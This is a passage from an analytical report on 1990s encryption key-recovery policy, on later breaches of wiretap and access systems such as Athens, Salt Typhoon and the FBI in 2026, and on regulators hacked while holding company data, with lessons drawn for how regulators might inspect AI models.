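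A second attack, Logjam, followed that year. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how it exploits Diffie-Hellman, a key-exchange method in which both computers do arithmetic with a shared prime number. The flaw was in TLS itself. A server signed the prime it had chosen but not the name of the mode, so a browser could mistake a weak export prime for an ordinary choice.

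Most of the work in breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime. The researchers spent a week on calculations for each of two common 512-bit primes, and could then break an individual key exchange in about 70 seconds. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 82% used a single prime that was built into many versions of the Apache web server. Because so many servers depended on it, that prime was a single point of compromise, even though it was public and no custodian held it.

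To measure exposure to the FREAK attack, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily and counted the servers that accepted export-grade RSA. Adrian and colleagues did a similar scan for export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

| Group of servers | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam, March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
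| HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | Not given |

The second Logjam figure is uncertain because the same paper's summary gives it as 3.4%. For FREAK, the sharp fall in the middle row probably reflects decisions by a few companies. Green noted that most of the vulnerable servers seemed to belong to content distribution networks, which deliver web pages for many sites, and that these networks were already removing the old modes.

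In the scans, a third of trusted servers still offered encryption whose strength the US government had limited for foreign customers in the 1990s. The people at risk included Americans visiting US government websites. The scans measured exposure to attack, not the number of victims, and FREAK also required a vulnerable browser and an attacker able to intercept the connection.

### Short keys and recoverable keys

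FREAK and Logjam are the best-measured evidence that the encryption policy of the 1990s damaged security, but neither attack involved key recovery, in which an agent holds a spare key. The products were equally weak against everyone because the numbers their encryption relied on were too short.

The 40-bit and 512-bit export limits date from 1992, before the White House announced Clipper, so the campaign for key recovery does not explain their origin. They served the intelligence agencies' interest in reading foreign traffic whether or not anyone adopted escrow. The campaign may explain why some limits lasted as long as they did, if the government kept them tight to make key recovery look attractive.

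After 1996, foreign customers could get longer keys by accepting key recovery. Suppose a company in Brazil could choose between an American product with 40-bit keys and one with 128-bit keys and a recovery agent. The second was probably safer against ordinary criminals, since anyone with enough computing power could break the first, but its long keys were less reassuring against the US government or a thief who robbed the agent. A 128-bit product without recovery would have been better against all of these threats, but the rule made such a product much harder to export.

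This comparison supports a limited version of the claim that key recovery weakens products. The government's attachment made Notes less secure, because someone could steal the private key and a programmer could mishandle the padding. These weaknesses are clear from the design, but there is no record of attackers using them, since few recoverable products reached customers. In mid-1998 Abelson and colleagues knew of no recovery system that met both the government's demands and users' needs for security and low cost.

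FREAK is therefore poor evidence against letting regulators inspect AI models. The closest AI equivalent would be a rule that made developers ship a version with weaker safeguards to some customers. Inspection does not require that, but it may require special software, which can remain in place long after anyone has a reason to keep it. Web servers were still running export modes in 2015, 15 years after the rules changed, and many operators removed them only after researchers published an attack. A developer that builds an interface for inspectors would need to switch it off when the inspection ends, and a regulator would need to check that the developer had done so.

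## The cryptographers' report of 1997 and its prediction

A month after the export bargain took effect, a group of cryptographers and computer scientists met at Sun Microsystems in California to study how key recovery would affect security. Eleven people wrote up the results. They included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who had helped invent public-key encryption; Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper; and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University, who had recently found flaws in a British government escrow protocol. Several of the others worked for technology companies, including Microsoft, which was lobbying against the export rules.

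In May, Blaze (1997) announced a preliminary version of the report in *Risks of key recovery* and wrote that the group had chosen not to endorse or condemn any particular proposal. The final version, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), came out on 27 May. The 1998 edition added a preface that answered critics.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" argued that no design could remove the danger of key recovery, because the danger came from what governments wanted it to do. Engineers could store users' keys or attach session keys to messages, and they could use one vault or several, with one agent or thousands. In every case, someone would have to protect a very sensitive secret for years while keeping it ready for use at short notice.

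### Three demands

The 1997 edition listed four government requirements: access without the user's knowledge, adoption everywhere, fast retrieval at any hour, and recovery of calls and messages in transit as well as stored files. The 1998 preface listed only the first three.

Secret access removes a safeguard that most offices have. Employees usually know who may open their files, and they can complain if the wrong person does. Abelson and colleagues called the key owner's vigilance the first line of defence against misuse. Under the government's plans, even a company that held its own keys would have had to keep the staff who released them separate from the keys' owners, so that nobody under investigation found out.

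Every product had to include key recovery, because a suspect could otherwise buy one without it. This included products whose users gained nothing from recovery. If the key to a telephone call becomes corrupted, for example, the two devices can agree on a new one, and nobody needs the old key.

The demand for speed ruled out some of the best precautions, such as the bank safe-deposit box where a company can keep its spare keys. An agent with two hours to answer the police could not use one, and a British proposal of March 1997 allowed only one hour. Deadlines this short would generally require a network between the agents and the police, which the cryptographers thought would be extraordinarily difficult to secure.

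Officials asked for all this. In July, FBI director Freeh (1997) told the Senate in *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh* that sensible companies would want a way to recover their stored files, but that only the police needed to decrypt communications in transit. He concluded that Congress could not leave the matter to the market. In September, Freeh asked for network providers to have "some immediate decryption ability available", as McCullagh reported in *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow; Denning on export ctrls*. Law enforcement agents told senators the same day that every encryption product sold in the United States should include key escrow.

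### How the demands create risks

Any recovery system adds a new path to the data, and this one was meant to be invisible to the user. Users probably will not notice that a key has leaked from an agent's office, though they may notice a break-in to their own computer.

The escrow agent's staff could misuse that access path because of greed, ideology or blackmail. A national police force might use it to help its country's companies. Abelson and colleagues supported this point only with a general remark that people in sensitive jobs had often betrayed trust.

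Nine months after the first edition, an NSA analyst went into more detail in the agency's *Threat and Vulnerability Model for Key Recovery* (1998), rating the likely attackers on three qualities.

| Attacker | Money | Access to the system | Tolerance for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies, organised criminals and hackers | High | Low | High |
| Dishonest staff at the recovery agent | Low | High | Low |
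| Dishonest police officers | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The analyst expected spies to bribe the agent's staff for access, because spies have money and the staff have little. The analyst also called the recovery centre a "lucrative target", because a single successful theft there would expose every user's recovery information. Abelson and colleagues had made the same prediction. They added that each encrypted message would have to carry a pointer to the place where the police could recover its key, and that thieves could follow the same pointer.

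Key recovery also destroys forward secrecy, which keeps past messages safe from a later key theft because their keys no longer exist. Two telephones with forward secrecy make a new key for each call and delete it when the call ends. After that, nobody, including the callers, can decrypt a recording. With key recovery, an agent must keep the key, or a means of getting it, for as long as the police might want the call. During those years the agent might cut its security budget, go bankrupt or be bought by one of the customer's competitors, and it could still decrypt the call. A rule could limit the damage by making agents destroy their keys after, say, 90 days, but then the police could not read older messages either.

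Someone could obtain a key with a forged request, without breaking into the escrow agent's computers. Before releasing a key, the agent has to check who is asking, whether the court order is real, whether it names the right user and whether it is still valid. It then has to recover the key, send it securely and record what it did. More than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States might request keys. In a small company, the person with the spare keys recognizes the boss's voice, but an agent dealing with thousands of police forces has to rely on documents, which people can forge, or on electronic signatures.

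Electronic signatures depend on their own keys. If the recovery system holds those too, a thief who obtains an officer's signature key can sign requests for other people's keys. Abelson and colleagues saw no reason to store signature keys, since anyone who loses one can cancel it and get another. But some products used the same key for signing and encryption, so leaving signature keys out would have been difficult. The NSA analyst pointed out that a dishonest officer could more easily add an extra name to a genuine request.

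The risk depends heavily on the number of agencies. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of letting a criminal send a convincing false request. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one such request in a year is about 1% with 100 agencies and about 82% with 17,000.

Abelson and colleagues expected the system to have thousands of products and agents by 2000, and hundreds of billions of recoverable session keys. They wrote that nobody in their field had run a secure system of that size. They also argued that key recovery makes products harder to design. There was some evidence for this, since researchers had already found weaknesses in most of the proposals, including the NSA's.

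### Granularity, scope and split keys

Two properties of a recovery system affect how much damage a mistake or theft can do. Granularity is how narrowly the recovery agent can meet a request. If the agent can release only a master key for a person or device, police who want one call get everything that key opens. If it can release single session keys, they get only that call, but they have to make another request for the next one. Scope is how much a thief could decrypt with the agent's own secret.

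Clipper had coarse granularity, because the police received a chip's permanent key. Lotus Notes had much finer granularity, because it helped the government with only one message key at a time. But its scope was about as wide as possible, since one private key covered every copy of the International edition.

According to Abelson and colleagues, the attachment design with a single agent's key is relatively easy to build and check, but its failures are among the worst. The agent has to use its private key whenever it recovers anything, which gives thieves and dishonest staff more chances to copy it. Several commercial products worked almost exactly this way.

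An agent could instead have a separate key for each customer, so that one stolen key would expose only that customer. Creating and distributing all those keys adds work and more chances for error. Separate keys help less against a thief who copies the agent's whole store.

Splitting keys between agents protects against that burglar, and the cryptographers accepted that it can reduce the risk. They estimated that splitting a key in two at least doubles the agents' costs, because each part is usually as long as the whole key and the agents must also coordinate. Splitting also leaves a weak point, because the police need the complete key and some computer has to assemble it.

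Suppose the police have requested a key, and a thief has a 5% chance of stealing it from a single escrow agent and, independently, a 2% chance of stealing it from the police computer. With these invented numbers, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%. If two agents each hold half the key, the thief must steal both halves, which has a 0.25% chance, and the total risk falls to 1 − (0.9975 × 0.98), or about 2.2%. Splitting the key removes about two-thirds of the risk, and nearly all the remaining risk is at the police computer. Splitting reduces the risk even more for keys that nobody has requested, because the police hold no copy, unless the thief can forge a request.

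### What the authors conceded

Abelson and colleagues wrote that small key recovery systems are not difficult to build, and that many organisations already had reliable ways of recovering their own data. A business that encrypts the only copy of its accounts has a good reason to keep a spare key. It can decide who may use that key and when to destroy it, and it usually does not need to hide the recovery from the employee concerned.

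The cryptographers also did not assess how much key recovery would help the police, or whether another method would help as much. Their cost estimate, "potentially many billions of dollars", was a rough judgement, and they admitted that nobody had a working economic model of such a system.

In the 1998 preface, the authors answered three criticisms. One was that they had assumed a single huge central system. They replied that their argument applied equally to many private agents, as the final 1997 text had said. This reply was fair, but their own discussion of scope shows that centralisation still matters a great deal, because a thief who robs one of a thousand small agents gets far less than one who robs the only agent.

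Other critics pointed out that companies in the Key Recovery Alliance were already developing products. The authors answered that many of these products had narrow uses, in which the extra risk might be acceptable, and that it was unclear whether they could work at the scale the government wanted. The remaining criticism was that the benefits outweighed the costs. The authors said this was for policymakers and the market to decide, though they put the burden of proof on supporters of key recovery. Their report could therefore show that key recovery had costs, but could not establish that those costs were too high.

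### The case for key recovery

The best defence came from Denning, the computer scientist who had reviewed Clipper for the government. Ten days after the final report appeared, she acknowledged in *Declaration on Encryption Policy* (Denning, 1997) that government access had potential costs and risks. She still judged that Clipper had offered very high security at low risk, although it was expensive and did not meet business needs. She wanted pilot projects to produce hard data, and thought a failure to deliver safe and affordable systems would be a reason to reject key recovery. She did not support making key recovery compulsory in the United States.

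This is a strong position, because the cryptographers had listed many ways for a system to fail without estimating how often any of them would happen. But the claim that Clipper's risk was low was also an expert's opinion, and it concerned a system that hardly anyone used. Pilot projects could not have settled the main dispute, because they are small and the cryptographers already agreed that small systems could work.

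The NSA defended key recovery on similar grounds. In Nextgov's *NSA report details risks of key-recovery technology* (1998), the agency said there would be "minimal risk" if designers took appropriate countermeasures against each threat its analyst had identified. Peter Neumann, one of the eleven authors, replied that ordinary operating systems and networks were too insecure for that. He thought disconnecting recovery systems from every network could reduce the risks, but the government's demand for quick access made this impractical.

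Freeh made the case for the benefits. Wiretaps had helped the FBI stop a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels. Encryption had frustrated 12 of the FBI's court-approved interceptions in 1996, up from 5 the year before. Over three years, the number of computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140. The numbers were still small, and Freeh was mainly worried about the trend. In 1992 an FBI unit had warned that within three years no more than 40% of criminal wiretaps would be intelligible, a forecast that proved badly wrong.

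### Keys under doormats

All eleven original authors and four new colleagues mention the 1992 forecast in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, had again asked for a way to read encrypted data. Neither had published a technical proposal, so the authors examined how access might work for a messaging app and for a locked smartphone.

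Forward secrecy had become much more important since 1997, because companies were rapidly adopting it to limit the damage from break-ins. The cryptographers said that every known form of third-party escrow was incompatible with it. They also said that if a system lets the police read messages from the past year, a thief who breaks into it can read them too.

Many newer products used authenticated encryption, in which a single key is used both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An escrow agent with that key could forge messages as well as read them. Similarly, a regulator that held such a key to encrypted AI safety logs could add false entries, and a developer accused of wrongdoing could claim that the regulator had done so.

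For smartphones, either the manufacturer or the police would need an extra key. A manufacturer would have to verify requests from thousands of police forces around the world. If American phones carried an FBI key instead, the FBI still could not open a phone that a visitor had bought abroad. Border officers who installed keys on visitors' phones could also install spyware. Countries such as the United States and China were unlikely to trust the same escrow agent for messages sent between them.

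The authors repeated some of their earlier concessions. Many companies escrowed the keys to their employees' laptops, which worked tolerably well within one business or a well-regulated industry. Banks and power grids also ran reliably on complex software, though thieves were stealing tens of millions of credit card records at a time.

The cryptographers' conclusions had become firmer by 2015. In 1998 they had written that "most" proposals for key recovery had weaknesses. Looking back in 2015, they wrote that all the openly proposed systems they knew of at the time had had major flaws. In 1998 they had described splitting keys among several holders as expensive but useful, but they now said that rapid access would make it impractical. Clipper's planners had intended to deliver split keys within two hours. The cryptographers had also once declined to condemn any proposal, but now they told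 legislators to reject new ones "out of hand" unless someone produced a concrete design and answered a long list of questions.

### Apple and the British government

The most prominent recent dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's online storage service, iCloud. Martin (2026) explains in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the feature keeps encryption keys on users' devices instead of Apple's servers, so Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. The British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring it to keep the ability to access iCloud accounts. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025.

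The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty challenged the government's powers the following month, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. For almost two years ministers would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. On 19 November 2026, three judges in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that policy in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) and confirmed that the government had issued the notice. Schneier (2026), who co-wrote the 1997 report with ten others, commented in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* that "we all kind of knew this".

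The government has not published the notice, and the tribunal has not yet considered whether it is lawful. A full hearing is likely in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. As of late November 2026, users outside Britain could still turn the feature on.

The British order resembles the plans of the 1990s in its secrecy, but it apparently needs no separate escrow agent, since Apple can hold the keys itself. Because of the order, British customers can no longer get the stronger protection, and the safety of their data depends partly on how well Apple guards its servers. This supports the claim that access requirements weaken products. It does not show that thieves will attack Apple's store of keys, though that store is larger than it would otherwise be.

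### Deduction and observation

Part of the 1997 report's argument needs no evidence. If a government agent can recover last year's messages, so can a thief who has everything the agent has. A system that keeps keys loses the security of destroying them. Adding recovery to a product therefore creates some extra risk, but logic alone cannot show how large that risk is.

The claim about design flaws rested on observation, but the best-known flaw in Clipper let users shut the police out and did not let outsiders listen in. It showed that recovery systems are hard to build correctly, but it did not show that outsiders will use them to read people's messages.

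The report's warning about criminals and spies attacking recovery agents was a forecast. It had no example of such a theft to cite in 1998, and governments dropped the policy before the forecast could be tested. Most of the evidence people now cite comes from other kinds of system. Preneel's 2026 lecture slides, *The ongoing crypto wars*, restate the case against access and list break-ins involving a Greek telephone company, the equipment maker Juniper and American wiretap systems. None of these was an escrow agent, so their relevance depends on how closely wiretap systems resemble one.

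The three demands are a useful test for AI rules, and most of the American proposals of 2026 include none of them in full. Under Senator Warner's bill, for example, the developer would know about the inspection, the rule would cover only the makers of frontier models, and the government would have at least 21 days. The cryptographers' points about forged requests and unmanageable scale therefore apply only weakly. Their point about rich targets still applies, because a store of model weights would be worth stealing from even if the government filled it slowly and openly. An audit key that let officials read a developer's logs within hours, without telling the developer, would bring back two of the three demands.

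## Wiretap access systems that were broken into

No government ran key escrow long enough to test the cryptographers' 1997 prediction that spies and criminals would attack it, but wiretap systems have a longer history. Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap, and many other countries have similar rules. Intruders are known to have reached such systems, or the records they produce, in Athens in 2004, at American carriers by 2024, and at the FBI in 2026.

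### How CALEA works

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994, eight months after NIST adopted the Clipper standard. The Federal Communications Commission's order *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) lists four capabilities that carriers must have. A carrier must be able to intercept a subscriber's communications, give access to call-identifying information (roughly, who called whom), and deliver both to the government. It must also do this unobtrusively, without exposing other people's calls or revealing whom the police are watching.

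CALEA does not let the police dictate how a carrier designs its network. A carrier complies if it follows a published industry standard. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

Section 105 contains the main safeguard. The GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, quotes the text. Any interception within a carrier's "switching premises" needs a court order or other lawful authority, and an employee of the carrier must take part in starting it, so the FBI cannot switch on a tap by itself. FCC rules also make carriers keep records of every interception, authorised or not.

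CALEA resembles key escrow because it requires every carrier's network to have a standing access path for the state before anyone is under suspicion. Customers cannot see or refuse it. But CALEA does not create a store of users' keys. A carrier's switches already handle ordinary calls in a form the carrier can read, so the police do not need a key. The law also excuses carriers from decrypting what their customers have encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it.

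An intruder who controls a wiretap system receives calls in readable form, but generally only those made after the break-in. The intruder may also find a list of the people the police are tapping. Stolen Clipper keys would have let a thief decrypt calls made years earlier, but only calls the thief had recorded.

### Athens, 2004 and 2005

In the Athens case, intruders used the interception function itself. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007).

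Vodafone Greece used switches from the Swedish company Ericsson, which had designed an interception system to satisfy wiretap laws in the countries where it sold its switches. Software inside the switch copied calls and sent them to the police, while a separate management program let the carrier's staff enter authorised taps and kept a record of them. Vodafone Greece had not bought the management program, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying software anyway. Its switches could then tap calls, but the company had no proper way to order a tap or notice one.

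The intruders wrote about 6,500 lines of code to operate the copying software.

1. In the summer of 2004 they loaded their code into several switches, which could accept changes without restarting.
2. The code kept its own hidden list of telephone numbers. When one of those phones made or received a call, the code told the switch to copy it.
3. The switch sent the copy to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, where the intruders could listen or record.
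4. The code hid itself from the switch's list of running software and from the checks that would have revealed a change. By typing six spaces after an ordinary command, the intruders could turn off the logs and alarms.

The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and the mayor of Athens. The operation ran for about seven months and was discovered by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their code, and the update stopped some text messages from being delivered. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate the fault, and Ericsson's engineers found the code in early March.

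Vodafone removed the code within days. This ended the tapping but alerted the intruders, who switched off the 14 phones before anyone could trace them. The company lost or deleted logs that might have shown who had loaded the code. A Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

The method is well established, but the intruders' identities and how they first got in are not. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought the intruders probably had help or knowledge from an insider, because few people could program these switches. In 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the US embassy in Athens.

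With the management program, staff might have discovered the operation by comparing the taps it listed with those running in the switches. An AI developer could make the same mistake with an inspection interface. If the tool that gives inspectors access to a model is separate from the program that records their visits, an intruder may be able to use the tool without being recorded.

### Salt Typhoon

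Salt Typhoon is security researchers' name for a group of hackers working for the Chinese government. In September 2024 news broke that the group had broken into American telephone and internet companies. According to the FCC, the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses rather than undiscovered flaws. They also used SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange instructions, for some early reconnaissance. But a former official said that SS7 was not their way into the American networks (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*).

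The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* describes how the Salt Typhoon hackers had access for years to at least nine American carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers obtained call records showing whom people spoke to, when, for how long and from where. In some cases they also intercepted calls and text messages. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

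Jen Easterly, then head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in January 2025 that her staff had spotted the same hackers on federal government networks before anyone understood that they were also in the carriers' networks.

There is good evidence that the hackers reached wiretap information. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. The privacy group EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) also says that the hackers gained access to wiretap requests made under CALEA.

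It is less clear how the hackers listened to calls. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that investigators concluded the hackers had breached the carriers' wiretap systems, which let them target politicians' calls. The official statement did not include that conclusion. Copying a list of court orders is different from starting a new tap, and hackers with enough control of a carrier's network could capture some traffic without using its wiretap system.

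On the public evidence, Salt Typhoon was a general network breach that reached the access system. The FCC explained in January 2025 that an intruder who enters through a customer website, an office computer or a supplier can move from machine to machine until they reach the surveillance equipment, even if that equipment is well protected.

### The FBI's surveillance network

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on one of its systems. An Associated Press story in Newsday quoted the notice the bureau sent to Congress. The system was unclassified, but it held the results of surveillance orders and personal information about people under investigation. Some of the results came from pen registers, which log the numbers a telephone dials, and trap-and-trace devices, which log the numbers that call it, but neither records what people say.

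The intruders got past the FBI's security controls by using infrastructure connected with a commercial internet service provider. The FBI called their techniques sophisticated and later confirmed that they had entered through a third party. It has not said when they got in, so the length of the breach is unknown.

On 23 March senior Justice Department officials classed the breach as a "major incident". Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) explains that this legal label covers breaches that are likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or that expose a large amount of personal information. The notice did not specify what the intruders had taken.

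Other details have weaker support. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the breach had exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) repeats a Fox News report that the breach affected only FBI systems in the Virgin Islands. In CPO Magazine's *FBI Surveillance System Security Breach Declared a Major Cyber Incident*, Michael Bell, who runs a security company, said the system was the FBI's main wiretap network, which also stores intercepted conversations. The FBI has not said so publicly.

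Phone numbers alone could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official, told Nextgov/FCW that a spy agency could use them to learn which of its contacts the FBI had found, and then cut ties or bring people home.

The intruders in this break-in attacked the custodian that receives the results of wiretaps, rather than a carrier's interception function. This makes the FBI's position closer to that of an escrow agent, although an escrow agent holds the means of reading messages, while the FBI's system held information that the police had already collected. In November, *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026) reported a separate suspected intrusion into the FBI's national database of warrants and criminal records.

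### Bad security or mandated access?

Defenders of wiretap laws can reply that poor security caused these breaches, and that a well-protected access system would have been safe. The Salt Typhoon case lends support to this argument. According to The Record, Biden administration officials concluded that the campaign would have been "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese" if carriers had taken basic precautions, such as installing security updates, watching for unusual activity, and requiring administrators to use a second proof of identity as well as a password.

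T-Mobile's experience also shows that CALEA does not make a disastrous breach inevitable. T-Mobile had to obey the same wiretap law and faced the same hackers, but it caught them early and largely avoided a wide breach. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues, after months of searching, physically cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre in Washington state.

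Poor security and the wiretap system itself can both contribute to the loss of a carrier's list of wiretap targets. Suppose a carrier has a 20% chance of a serious intrusion in a given year, and intruders who get in have a 25% chance of reaching the wiretap system and taking the list. With these invented numbers, the chance of losing the list is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. Better security that halved the number of intrusions would cut the chance to 2.5%. Having no wiretap system would cut it to zero, although the intruders would still steal everything else.

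It is fairer to ask what the intruders would have obtained without the access feature. The answers differ widely, and some are matters of judgement.

| What the intruders obtained | Likely result without the access feature |
|---|---|
| Athens: live calls from about 100 phones | Much harder, because they would have had to write their own call-copying software |
| Salt Typhoon: customers' call records | The same loss, because carriers keep these records for their own business |
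| Salt Typhoon: some calls and texts | Unclear, because the public evidence does not settle how the hackers captured them |
| Salt Typhoon: information about court-ordered surveillance | Probably a smaller loss, because carriers would still receive court orders but might not keep them in a networked wiretap system |
| FBI: surveillance results and targets' numbers | Much the same loss, because any agency that carries out surveillance has to keep the results |

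The reply about poor security is strongest for the customer records that Salt Typhoon took, because CALEA did not create those records and removing the wiretap systems would not have protected them.

The argument that poor security was to blame is weakest for Athens. Vodafone Greece could have protected its switches better, but the precautions that US officials recommended after Salt Typhoon might not have stopped an insider who knew how to program the switches. The copying software was also on the switches because of wiretap laws, even though Vodafone had not bought the system for managing it. A country that requires an access feature can create a risk for customers elsewhere if manufacturers find it easier to ship the same software to everyone.

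The FBI breach raises a different problem for the reply. Few organisations have more reason than the FBI to hide the names of the people they are watching, and intruders still reached its records. If even custodians with strong reasons to protect their records often have weak security, legislators should expect weak security when they estimate the risk of an access rule. But three cases cannot show how often break-ins happen. Hundreds of carriers have run wiretap systems for decades, and most have had no publicly known break-in. Some may have had one without noticing, since the Athens operation might have gone on much longer if the text messages had kept working.

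### What US regulators have required since

A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA described "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but Gallagher found that the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it immediately would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon breaches. That may be too optimistic, since the hackers did not get in through SS7, one of the weaknesses in the report.

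In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC decided that section 105 of CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, by hackers as well as by the police. It said that carriers would be unlikely to comply unless they changed default passwords, limited each employee's access, used multifactor authentication and patched known flaws. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would have made companies write security plans and certify each year that they had done so.

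The requirement lasted ten months. Three industry groups asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and in November 2025 it did so by a vote of 2 to 1. The groups welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). The FCC now held that section 105 applied only to interceptions inside a carrier's switching premises, and that "interception" meant capturing communications as they travelled, not taking stored data. It also decided it could not enforce the law's general duties without first adopting specific rules.

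On that reading, section 105 may do little to protect some of what Salt Typhoon is known to have taken. A file listing court-ordered taps is stored data, and a hacker can copy it without intercepting a call. Bell's complaint that nobody had ever required carriers to secure their wiretap systems was too broad, since section 105 has always required controls on who can start a tap. But after the FCC's reversal, the duty covered much less than the route the hackers had used.

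The FCC also considered the January ruling vague and thought it made little sense to place the same demands on carriers of every size. It preferred to rely on voluntary commitments from carriers, which had agreed to install updates faster, review who had access to their systems, close unnecessary outbound connections, search more actively for intruders and share more information with each other and the government. The FCC called this a significant change since January. However, much of its evidence came from the industry groups, and a carrier that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no automatic penalty.

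In July 2026 the GAO found that the reversal was itself a rule, which the FCC should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had argued that it was only reconsidering an earlier decision. Once an agency submits a rule, Congress has 60 days to use special procedures to overturn it.

The FCC still imposes some binding security rules. SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026) reports that in June it required participants in the national emergency alert systems to use strong passwords and firewalls and to install security updates promptly. Seven months earlier, it had stopped requiring carriers to take much the same kinds of precautions under CALEA.

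The main proposal in Congress for carriers, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act, is also voluntary. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced it in September 2026. According to The Record, a working group of companies, security experts and officials would write best practices and review them every two years. Carriers could choose whether to follow them, and could pay an independent assessor to certify that they did. Warner had criticised the FCC for scrapping the mandatory rules and warned that voluntary codes without penalties would leave Chinese hackers free to continue.

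## Regulators that were hacked while holding company data

Like a bank or a chemical plant, an AI developer that files a report with a regulator depends on a second organisation to keep its information secret. The record of ordinary regulators is probably the best evidence of how well custodians protect what they collect. It fits AI oversight more closely than the FBI breach of 2026 does, because the FBI gathered its surveillance records itself, while regulators hold copies of files that companies could have kept to themselves.

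### Chemical plants' security plans

From 2007 to 2023, US facilities with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them to the government through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. CISA (2024), the agency that ran the tool, listed what companies had filed in a letter to them. Each facility first submitted a survey of its chemicals, storage and site layout. Facilities covered by the rules then submitted an assessment of their vulnerabilities and a plan of their security measures. Companies also sent the names and birth dates of workers and visitors, which officials checked against a terrorist watchlist.

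The more frank a plant's vulnerability assessment is, the more it helps both the regulator and anyone who steals it. The same is true of an AI developer's report on attacks that worked.

The intruder got in through Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets staff log in from outside the office. On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with newly discovered flaws in Ivanti's products. CISA's director later told Congress that the agency had rapidly followed its own order, but the intrusion still began on 23 January. The intruder installed a webshell, a small program that takes commands through a web page, and used it several times over two days. A security researcher and one of CISA's suppliers alerted the agency, which took the system offline on 26 January.

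CISA told the companies that it had found no sign that the intruder got beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. It said the files were encrypted and the keys were hidden from the intruder. Two months earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had given Congress a less reassuring account, in a notice that Senator Grassley (2025) attached to a letter demanding more answers. According to the notice, copies of the encryption keys were stored on the same system as the data, although CISA believed the system's design hid them. The tool held personal details of 506,191 people, and it was so old and logged so little activity that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence".

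CISA finished its investigation between the notice and the letter, so it may have learned something reassuring, but later analysis cannot recover records that an old system never made.

The department also told Congress that much of the information about the plants might be public anyway. That is more plausible for a plant's layout than for the plant's own list of its weak points.

An AI regulator could easily repeat two smaller failures. Filings had stopped in July 2023, but six months later the old ones were still on a system that an intruder could reach from the internet. CISA also had no contact details for the people it had vetted, so in June, nearly five months after the break-in, it had to ask the companies to warn them.

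### A bank regulator's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets, by S&P Global's count. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC about unusual activity in a service account, a login meant for software. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the account had administrator rights and that someone had been using it to open the agency's mailboxes.

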